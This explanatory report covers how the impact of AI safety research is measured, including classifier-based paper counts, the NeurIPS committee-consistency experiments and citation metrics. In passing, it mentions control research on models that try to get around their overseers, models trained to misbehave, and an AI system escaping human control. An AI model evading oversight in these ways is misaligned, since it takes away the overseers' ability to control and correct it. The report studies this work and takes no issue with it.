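# How the impact of AI safety research is measured: publications, citations, adoption, trust and incidents

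## What it would mean for AI safety research to have an impact

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing unintended or serious harm. It includes work on training models to refuse dangerous requests, working out what happens inside trained models (interpretability), testing for dangerous abilities, and monitoring systems in use. Universities, AI companies, nonprofit institutes and governments pay for it, and each has reasons to want to know what it has achieved.

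Strictly, the impact of AI safety research is the difference between the harm AI systems do and the harm they would have done without the research. Nobody can observe the harm that would have happened, and the harm that did happen is only partly recorded. So people use indicators instead, such as papers, citations, companies that use a method, and test scores. An indicator is something countable that stands in for a quality no one can observe directly. For example, a school district might use changes in pupils' test scores as an indicator of good teaching.

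### Where the field begins and ends

People who count AI safety research define it differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks AI papers by topic. It found no accepted definition of AI safety, so it wrote its own: research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes robustness to bad input data, explainability, bias and the training of users, among other topics. It excludes philosophical argument about what fairness is, as well as most work on privacy. Staff labelled articles by hand under this definition, and ETO trained a classifier to emulate their judgements. ETO asks readers to treat the resulting figures as estimates.

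*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of papers at three large machine learning conferences, defines AI safety much more narrowly. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, counting it as safety only if it concerned frontier models (the most capable ones) or misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend). Papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainability went into a separate class, as did papers on ethics and fairness. Research on reducing a chatbot's false medical answers would therefore count as AI safety research for ETO, but most likely not in the 2026 analysis.

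There is also no clear boundary between safety research and research that simply makes AI better, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) state in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more useful.

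The choice of definition carries a dispute about which harms matter. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, as the thing that defines the field. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a problem any reliability engineer would recognise. In their view the existential framing shuts out people who work on safety for other reasons, and breeds resistance among those who doubt the predictions. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, deliberately adopt a narrow definition, because that is the one on which AI companies act, and then attack it for placing racial discrimination outside "safety" however much damage it does. (They concede that part of the split follows from the definition itself.)

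AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped the co-authors of 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one community or the other. They trace the divide to critics of safety research, who say that speculative catastrophes draw money and talent away from people whom AI already harms, and critics of ethics research, who say that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to build anything from. Someone persuaded by the critics of safety research would count a fall in discriminatory lending decisions as a success for the whole field, while someone using the narrow definition would not count it. A claim that "AI safety research works" therefore means little unless the person making it specifies which research and which harms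 they mean.

### From a grant to a prevented harm

Whatever the definition, the route from research to result runs through roughly the same links. Evaluators call such a route, with its assumptions written out, a theory of change. TASO's *Theory of Change*, guidance from a British organisation that studies programmes in higher education, has planners start from the long-term change they want and then ask what outcomes, outputs and inputs it requires. For AI safety research the result looks like this:

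| Link | What people count | What must hold for it to lead to the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Money and people | Grants, researchers, trainees | The work addresses a real problem and yields something worth publishing |
| Papers | Papers accepted | The result is sound, and other researchers notice it |
| Attention from other researchers | Citations | Developers or regulators notice too, and the method works outside the laboratory at a cost they will bear |
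| Adoption | Products, standards and rules that use the result | The adopter applies it properly, and would not have done something equally good anyway |
| Changed behaviour of AI systems | Safety test scores, failure rates | Systems behave in use as they do in tests, and the behaviour in question was causing harm |
| Fewer or milder harms | Incidents, and incidents per unit of use | (End of the chain. The records must catch the harms, and no other cause must explain the fall.) |

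In an invented case, a university group wins a grant and trains a chatbot to check each medical statement against a library of clinical guidelines before it answers. The paper gets into a leading conference, and two hundred later papers cite it. A large AI company builds the method into its own chatbot. The share of false answers falls from 12% to 4% on a benchmark, in this case a fixed set of exam-style medical questions, so every indicator so far is favorable.

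The number of people hurt may still not change, for several reasons. Exam questions list every symptom in medical language, but a worried parent may leave out the one that matters, and checking against guidelines does not fix that. The errors that disappeared may have been ones nobody acted on, such as the wrong year for a drug's approval. Use may also grow. A 12% error rate on a million medical questions a month produces 120,000 false answers, and so does a 4% rate on three million. Or the company may have had an equally good method of its own ready for the same release, in which case errors would have fallen just as much without the research.

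Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it, and it has no fixed place on the chain. Users who trust an accurate chatbot may follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored. But users who notice that the chatbot has improved may also stop ringing the pharmacist, so that each remaining error does more damage.

The chain can also understate impact. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have reasons not to publish safety research, since a paper takes time to write and may help competitors or people trying to get around a safeguard. A method that goes straight from a company's laboratory into its product may prevent harm without producing any papers or citations.

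Little published safety research draws on evidence from deployed systems, where AI might harm people. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They found automated metrics in 93.8% of the papers and evidence from deployed systems in 0.8%. The true share using deployed systems is probably somewhat higher, because abstracts omit details, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

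### How an indicator can go wrong

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what people take it to measure. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers. The example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. The contested terms include "harmlessness", which is a problem for AI safety research because its purpose is to reduce harm. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

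Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the problem through something simpler, a person's height. Each reading with a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

*reading = true height + error*

The average of many readings approaches the true value if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if they lean in one direction. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more than women, so the average of a million profiles is precise but too high. Jacobs and Wallach advise stating the assumptions that link a measurement to what it is meant to measure, and testing them before using the measurement. In AI safety, too, a larger count does not fix a poor indicator, so if papers are accepted for reasons unrelated to harm, ten thousand papers are no better a guide to harm than a hundred.

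A valid indicator also tends to lose its value as evidence once people gain by improving it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. New York police officers, for instance, manipulated crime reports to make the crime statistics look better. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) uses that case to introduce a study of more than 120 million academic papers. Over the decades, papers became shorter while author lists and reference lists grew longer, as one would expect if researchers were trying to raise their publication and citation counts. Email and easier collaboration might also explain these changes, so they are consistent with Goodhart's law but don't prove it.

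Judging impact also requires an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the research or programme. In a vaccine trial, the placebo group provides that estimate. AI safety research seldom has a comparable group, so people compare results before and after instead. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates that design among the weakest, especially with only one measurement before and one after, because other things could have caused the change. It allows an exception for the rare case in which the intervention is the only plausible explanation. That exception would not apply to the chatbot example, because the company probably also changed the model's size and training data between releases.

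### Who relies on the indicators

Whether a weak indicator is good enough depends on who is using it and for what decision. The most familiar indicator, acceptance of a paper, is a by-product of conferences choosing what to include. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, accepted 5,355 papers that year and rejected 8,408. Universities use counts of papers and citations to compare researchers, and others use them to compare universities.

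Funders want to know where their next grant would add the most. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic, partly to help outside funders avoid paying for work the companies would do anyway. They found no papers on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, and judged that companies had little incentive to study those risks. This approach applies counterfactual reasoning to grantmaking, but they warn that their count isn't enough to identify good grants, because it doesn't measure how promising each line of research is.

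Training programmes can show funders what their participants publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, as the lead organisation on 48 papers. It does not score how much any paper reduces risk, because language models judged that badly and human judgements sometimes conflicted.

AI companies use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The frameworks that Silva and Oduro describe set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mainly in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and call for action when a model nears one. Governments have the broadest question to answer, and the UK government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book*, asks officials to establish what effects a programme has, for whom and why. A citation count can help a university choose between two job candidates,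 but it is far from enough to answer this question.

### Events that have never happened

Some AI safety research aims to prevent events that have never happened, such as an attack that kills thousands with a weapon an AI system helped to design, or a highly capable system permanently escaping human control. If no such event occurs, the research may have prevented it, but so may a law, a technical obstacle or luck, or the danger may have been small all along. The absence of such events alone therefore doesn't show whether the research had an effect.

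A decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that safety research works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year without the research and 0.5% a year if the research works. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% if the research is useless and about 95% if it works. Someone who began the decade 50% confident that the research works should end it about 51% confident.

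Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. The comparison works well for the everyday faults of AI systems. It is less helpful for defining the impact of safety research, because aviation engineers learned a great deal from crashes, which they could count and examine.

The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* describes process tracing, a method for single cases with no counterfactual and nothing to compare them with. The evaluator writes down how the programme supposedly brought about the result, works out what one would observe if that account were true, and looks for that evidence. Suppose researchers devise a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If the test reduces the danger, there should be companies that ran it, models that did worryingly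 well on it, and releases that a company delayed or altered as a result. The claim of impact becomes more believable if the evaluator finds these things and less believable if not. But the amount of harm prevented also depends on how likely anyone was to attempt an attack, which this evidence about developers' actions doesn't show.

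## Publication counts and conference acceptance

Papers are the earliest product of AI safety research that can be counted in bulk, so claims about how fast the field is growing usually rely on paper counts. Acceptance at a leading conference adds a judgement of quality, because experts have read the paper and a committee has chosen it over others. Both measures are less reliable than they seem, because the count changes several-fold depending on the definition of safety, and a second committee would reject about half of the papers a conference accepts.

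### How a classifier finds safety papers

The figures in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* imply that researchers published more than two million AI articles between 2018 and 2023. That is too many to read, so a program called a classifier picks out the ones about safety. Some classifiers, including ETO's, learn from hand-labelled examples, while others are language models that follow a written definition of AI safety.

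Every classifier misses some safety papers and wrongly flags some papers on other subjects. The wrong flags do more damage than one might expect, because safety papers are rare and there are so many others to get wrong. Take an invented collection of 10,000 papers, of which 200, or 2%, are truly about safety. The classifier finds 90% of those, which is 180 papers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. It therefore reports 670 safety papers, a share of 6.7%, and only about 27% of its hits are right. With *s* for the true share, the sum is:

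*reported share = 0.90 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)*

Someone who knows both error rates can solve this for *s* and recover the true 2%. Without those rates, even the trend is hard to interpret. If the true share doubles to 4%, the reported share rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%. If the true share stays at 2% but new vocabulary in ordinary papers causes the classifier to wrongly flag 7% of them, the reported share rises to 8.7%.

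### Three counts of the field

ETO's count is the widest, at about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over those years. The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and ETO warns that its classifier sometimes flags articles wrongly.

ETO has since moved its window forward a year, to 2019–2024. The newer data list 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The difference between this total and the earlier 45,000 is not a reliable measure of growth. In the older data, 30% of the articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. American output cannot have fallen to 11,829 in the newer window, because the newer data also show it growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The drop more likely comes from improvements to the underlying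 collection, including more accurate records of where authors work, which ETO mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

The 2026 analysis of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three big machine learning conferences, uses the much narrower definition described earlier, limited to frontier models and misalignment. It counts 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Silva and Oduro also used a narrow definition and examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

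| Papers covered | Definition | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 (without NeurIPS 2026) | Narrow | 2,328 of 55,794 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 of 69,290 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

The narrow definition produces the larger share, and much of the gap comes from the years covered. Safety papers were scarce at the three big conferences until 2024. From 2019 to 2023, which is most of ETO's original window, they made up 215 of 22,661 papers, or 0.9%. That is less than half of ETO's 2%, as one would expect from a narrower definition. The denominators also differ, because ETO divides by AI research of every kind, including many medical applications, whereas the conferences mostly publish work on machine learning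 methods, where interest in frontier models is much more common.

In both narrow counts, the safety share was about 1.5% in 2023 and a little over 6% in 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same three conferences supply 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count, the definitions are similar, and both projects used DeepSeek language models. If those models tend to misclassify the same kinds of papers, both counts would contain the same error.

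False positives alone probably cannot explain the growth. The classifier for the three-conference analysis labelled just 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so its false positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%, even if all nine were mistakes. The same rate in 2026 would account for about 40 of that year's 999 safety papers. The rate may have risen, since far more papers now deal with language models and use words such as "alignment" in passing, but it would have had to rise enormously to explain the growth. A change in how researchers describe their work is harder to rule out. If a researcher who would once have written about "robustness" presents the same experiment as a defence against misuse, a classifier that reads titles and abstracts will count it as a new safety paper.

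Silva and Oduro checked their labels more carefully than most. Their first pass kept all 3,172 papers that might be about safety, and a second pass with longer instructions removed nearly a third. They then had a second language model, from another developer, label a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper. Most papers passed this test, though, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.46, which is moderate. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disputed papers and agreed with the original label on 29. This check cannot catch papers that both models mislabeled.

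The definition of safety matters far more than these errors. Silva and Oduro matched their papers with those in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study, described earlier, which counted robustness, uncertainty and all work on explaining models as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% as safety, 31% as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning. The 27.3% is close to the 27% in the invented example only by coincidence, since Roytburg and Miller included most of these papers deliberately.

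The counts also hide large differences between topics. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with deceptive models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or methods for keeping an untrustworthy model under control. The number of safety papers has grown 38-fold since 2020, but a reader who sees only that figure might reasonably assume that a good part of the research is about catastrophic risks.

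Organisations and funders dedicated to AI safety now account for a smaller share of the safety papers at the three big conferences. In 2019 they produced or funded 5 of the 9 papers, and in 2026 they produced or funded 150 of the 954 whose text was available. Dedicated organisations publish more each year, but most of the growth now comes from other researchers. This is decent evidence that AI safety has entered mainstream machine learning. It is harder for a funder to credit its own grants with the growth, since it would need to show that the newcomers would have worked on something else without the grants.

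### How a conference chooses papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the leading ones reject most submissions. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of its 9,122 submissions in 2021, or 25.6%. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read the papers without knowing who wrote them. Nearly every paper received scores from 1 to 10 from at least three reviewers. The authors replied, and the reviewers discussed the replies. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then recommended a decision. Most accepted papers appeared as posters. The organisers gave 260 a more prominent "spotlight" and chose 55 for talks.

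Machine learning is unusual in having tested whether a second set of reviewers would agree with the first.

### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran an experiment on peer review as chairs of NeurIPS 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each paper to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed the process. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers as chairs of NeurIPS 2021 and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

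| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% |

In 2014 one committee accepted 22 papers that the other rejected and rejected 21 that the other accepted, for a total of 43 disagreements. The chance figure for 2021 is the disagreement rate expected if both committees had accepted papers at random. The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, so they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but their rate was closer to chance than to full agreement.

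The disagreement rate of 23% is low partly because both committees rejected most papers. Accept precision leaves those papers out by measuring the share of papers accepted by one committee that a second, independent committee would also accept. In 2014 the two committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, with 22 in common, so accept precision was 50.6%, averaged across the committees. In 2021 they accepted 206 and 195 papers, with 99 in common, for an average of 49.4%. (The figure of 50.6% also appears in accounts of 2021, but there it is the share of accepted papers that the other committee did not accept.) If the committees had chosen papers at random, accept precision would have been about 25% in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

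The 2014 result is based on so few accepted papers that Cortes and Lawrence put the true value anywhere between about 38% and 64%. The 2021 experiment was five times as large and produced nearly the same figure. But authors in that experiment knew they had two sets of reviews, and some concentrated on answering the more favourable set, which could have made the committees disagree more.

Selection for a talk or spotlight in 2021 was barely better than acceptance as a poster at predicting whether a second committee would accept a paper, at least in this small sample. One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. On average, 88.8% of one committee's choices were missing from the other's list of honours, though many of them were still accepted as posters. Each committee rejected 13 of the other's choices outright, or 48% overall, compared with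 51% for papers that a committee had accepted as ordinary posters.

This randomness in acceptance decisions has little effect on the count of safety papers across a whole conference. The two committees in 2021 accepted similar numbers of papers, 206 and 195, even though half the papers were different. Acceptance is less reliable for judging a single paper, a young researcher or a small group. If a safety group submits twenty papers, each with a 25% chance of getting in, it can expect five acceptances, but the actual number will vary by luck, falling between two and eight more than nine times in ten. The same caution applies to programmes that advertise their paper totals.

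Authors can also resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, and their publication lists don't show the earlier rejections. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers rejected from NeurIPS in 2014 and found that 427 had been published elsewhere, many at conferences of similar standing. If a paper has a one in four chance at each conference and the decisions are independent, it has a 68% chance of being accepted at least once in four attempts.

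### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

*score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own view of the paper*

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once scores were corrected for leniency, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. In a simulation with that much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, accept precision was a little over 60%, within the margin of error of the real result.

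Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the acceptance threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They called the paper borderline in 48% of replies, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together.

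NeurIPS 2021 also let reviewers flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which is probably where the process most directly considered whether research could do harm. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with 3 in common. Random flagging would have produced less than one shared paper on average, so the reviewers' ideas of what to look for overlapped, but only slightly.

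More agreement between committees would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the length of the reference list, and so always agree but on the wrong decisions. If errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may even be preferable, because they keep a conference from rejecting the same type of paper every year. This matters for a young field such as AI safety, whose papers may differ from what reviewers are used to.

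### Whether review scores predict influence

To test whether the committees had picked the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't rule out a weak relationship.

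Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.22, which is clearly above zero. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. The contrast with accepted papers may be partly statistical, because nearly all accepted papers had scored well and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow band of scores. A correlation of 0.22 is also modest, corresponding to about 5% of the variation in citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

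Reviewers in 2014 also marked whether a paper could have a major impact, separately from rating its quality. Among accepted papers, this mark predicted citations slightly better than the quality rating did, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, though nobody had intended it as one. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and other researchers more likely to cite the paper.

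More recent evidence is more favorable to reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had language models score submissions to ICLR 2025 in several ways and compared the scores with human reviews and with citations. The human scores tracked citations better than nearly all of the machine scores did. This need not conflict with the 2014 result, because the submissions included weak papers as well as strong ones, and Cortes and Lawrence found a relationship between scores and citations among the weaker papers. The ICLR papers had also had at most two years to collect citations.

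Predicting which papers will change a field is harder still. Huang and Zhou mention an experiment in which a small language model used the titles and abstracts of ICLR papers to rate how disruptive each paper would be. Given one paper from the 2% most cited by later ICLR papers and one from the rest, the model would rate the more cited paper higher only 42% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

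Citations are a flawed measure of the impact of safety research. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations do not show whether industry or government has adopted an idea. A reviewer who predicted citations perfectly might still be unable to tell which papers would prevent harm.

### More submissions, and AI on both sides

Nobody has published a third such experiment, so later estimates rely on ordinary review scores. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026; a different Huang) used 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. He estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, modeled how scores lead to decisions, and then simulated two committees for each paper. With the number of reviewers ICLR used each year, the committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. In the 2025 simulation, one committee rejected about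 a third of the papers the other accepted.

These numbers are probably too low. Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, excluding withdrawn papers, and with four reviewers per paper it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with the actual rate of 26.6%. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores reflect discussion among reviewers. Discussion brings scores closer together, which inflates the model's estimate of how much reviewers agree about a paper's quality.

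The evidence suggests that conference reviewing has always been as noisy as it is now, although researchers often complain that it has become more random as conferences have grown. Huang found no reliable upward trend in disagreement at ICLR as submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. ICLR's move from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021 helped keep disagreement down. With the number of reviewers held fixed, disagreement rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of this rise disappears when he includes withdrawn papers, which have become much more common and which both committees would mostly have rejected. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment also showed no clear change from 2014.

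Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 75,800 reviews of 19,490 submissions to ICLR 2026, two-thirds more submissions than the year before. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of those submissions but 39% of the papers it recorded as accepted or rejected. Authors presumably withdrew most of the papers with no recorded decision. Someone who wants to make the conference look selective, or a paper look exceptional, can truthfully cite the 27% figure.

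AI systems now do part of the reviewing. In 2026 AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every main-track submission an AI-written review, and in 2025 ICLR ran a randomised trial of AI feedback to reviewers. Some reviewers also use AI without disclosing it. According to research that Huang cites, language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024, including about 10.6% at ICLR 2024. Those figures predate much better models, and Huang made no estimate of his own for later years.

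AI reviews could make experiments like those of 2014 and 2021 harder to interpret. The ICLR 2026 analysis that Huang and Zhou cite found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. Two committees that relied on the same model would reach the same decision more often, so accept precision would rise even if the decisions were no better, as in the example of the reference lists. In the same analysis, the scores of 60 papers rose after a program rewrote them, mostly changing the style and adding no experiments, a method any author can exploit.

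Huang and Zhou's own tests also show that a model reviewer can fail to reject weak papers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had human scores. It flagged only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had placed below the bar for acceptance. Its scores correlated weakly with the human ranking, at 0.20, compared with 0.45 between a single human reviewer and the average of the others. The models in these tests were far behind the best of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems could do with the full text of a paper. They are still a reason to check that a model can reject papers before using it as a reviewer.

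Researchers also use AI to help write papers. Silva and Oduro disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to look for related work, revise text and review code, in addition to the models that sorted their data. This is not improper and probably lets researchers do more, but it weakens the link between the number of papers and the amount of research behind them. For example, a group that used to write two papers a year might write four from the same experiments, which would double its paper count.

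### The case for counting accepted papers

Peer review filters papers better than chance. In 2014, a paper rejected by one committee had about an 18% chance of acceptance by the other, against 25% if the committees had drawn lots. In 2021, the figures were 14.9% and 22.7%. Reviewers also caught specific problems in 2021, when some split decisions arose because one committee had noticed a faulty proof, a flawed method or earlier work that had already done the same thing.

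The same cases also show that a committee can miss a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, after the other committee found such a flaw. In a normal year, with only the committee that accepted them, those papers would have gone into the proceedings. Acceptance is still a reasonable first filter for choosing what to read, but it is much too weak for an engineer deciding whether to rely on a safety method in a product used by millions of people.

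Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that accepting fewer papers, which may raise a conference's prestige, would make its choices harder to reproduce. If NeurIPS had rejected the posters that area chairs were willing to drop, the other committee would have rejected 63% of the remaining accepted papers, up from 51%. If it had let in the rejected papers that area chairs were willing to accept, the figure would have been 43%.

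A better argument for the indicator is based on who attends the conferences. Silva and Oduro found 97% of their safety papers at general machine learning and language conferences and only 63 papers at the three ethics conferences. People who build AI systems go to the general conferences, where safety papers compete with work on making models faster or more capable. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% of accepted papers can therefore be read as a measure of how far safety has become a normal subject for machine learning researchers, whether or not each paper deserved to be accepted.

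### Work that never reaches a conference

A large part of AI safety research appears as preprints, workshop papers, technical reports and blog posts that reviewers at ICLR and NeurIPS never see, and some of it would not interest them. Companies publish some safety research on their own websites when they release a model, and some stays private for the commercial and security reasons described earlier. Silva and Oduro also left out journals, workshops and the conference tracks for new datasets and benchmarks, so their count excludes many of the tests that developers use to judge whether a model is safe.

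The omissions don't fall evenly across topics. Control research, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers, accounts for 9 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference analysis. Research on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, accounts for 5. Either very few people work on these problems or most of them publish elsewhere, and a funder cannot tell which from a count of accepted papers. A funder who judged control research by those 9 papers might pay for work that already exists as a technical report, or give up on the topic because no one seems to work on it.

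## Citation counts

Citation counts may be a better guide than conference acceptance to which safety research matters. Hundreds of later papers may build on a technical report that no conference ever reviewed, and citations come from many researchers over several years, while acceptance depends on a handful of reviewers in one season. How good a guide a count is depends on how someone made it and why other researchers cited the paper.

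### How an index makes the count

A citation count is the number of later works that list a given work among their references. The number comes from an index, a database of papers and their reference lists. OpenAlex, an open index of about 322 million works, explains its procedure in a help page, *Citations*. It takes each paper's reference list from a source such as Crossref, a registry of publishers' records, though many Crossref records contain no references. It can also read the list from the PDF if the paper is free to access. Software then tries to match every reference to a work already in the index, first by DOI, a permanent identifier, and otherwise by details such as the title, which is less reliable. Only matched references are counted, and each adds one to the cited work's total.

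ETO combines OpenAlex with four other sources, according to ETO's *Documentation*, and has to recognise when two records are for the same paper. If the software treats a preprint and its conference version as separate works, the paper's citations are split between them.

The choice of documents can matter more than these errors. The Leiden Ranking, which compares universities, covers only journal articles, so it would exclude most of the safety papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. The time window also matters. The ranking's edition for papers from 2019 to 2022 counts citations up to the end of 2023, which gives the oldest papers five years to collect citations and the newest only one.

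### The main variants

Suppose a safety group has published ten papers, with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 260 citations. (The numbers are invented.) The usual measures give very different pictures of this group:

| Measure | Formula | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total citations ÷ number of papers | 28 |
| Median | Middle value when the papers are in order | 2 |
| h-index | Largest *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each | 3 |
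| Fractional credit | Citations × (the group's authors ÷ all authors), added up over the papers | 124, if the group supplied two of the five authors of the top paper and every author of the rest |
| Field-weighted impact | Citations ÷ average for works of the same field, year and type | 1.75, if that average is 16 |
| Share in the top 10% | Papers among the field's most cited 10% for their year ÷ number of papers | 10%, if the cut-off is 35 citations |

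The mean of 28 does not represent any of these papers, because one has 260 citations and the other nine average 2.2. If the most cited paper had 2,600 citations, the group's mean would rise to 262, while the median, the h-index and the share in the top 10% would stay the same.

The h-index is usually calculated for a person. Here the third most cited paper has 4 citations, which is at least 3, but the fourth has only 3, so *h* is 3. The index can never fall during a career, so it favours people who have worked for a long time.

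Fractional credit matters because AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions. If every institution receives full credit for a joint paper, the same citations count several times. Joint papers also tend to attract more citations (Traag, 2024), so full credit favours institutions that collaborate a lot.

Field-weighted impact and the top 10% both compare a paper with its peers. This group's field-weighted impact is 75% above average, but its share of papers in the top 10% of their field is exactly average, at one in ten.

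### Are safety papers cited more?

According to ETO, the average AI safety article published between 2018 and 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. ETO's previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported averages of 33 and 16 for 2017 to 2022.

These are means, and the real distribution is also lopsided. ETO's *AI safety* page, which has newer data for 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, averaging 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 rank among the most cited tenth of safety articles for their year, and they average 235.3. This 14% of the articles received about 68% of the citations, and the rest average about 18. The averages therefore show that safety research has produced some very widely cited papers, but showing that a typical safety paper gets more attention than a typical AI paper would require comparing medians.

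Safety research grew especially fast in 2023, so the later edition includes many papers that had little time to collect citations. The fall from 33 to 28 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that interest declined.

Classification errors also affect the comparison. In ETO's validation tests, 73% of the articles its classifier labelled as safety were about safety by ETO's definition. If the other 27% had the general AI average of 16 citations, the true safety average would be about 32 rather than 28. If they were cited unusually often, the true average would be lower.

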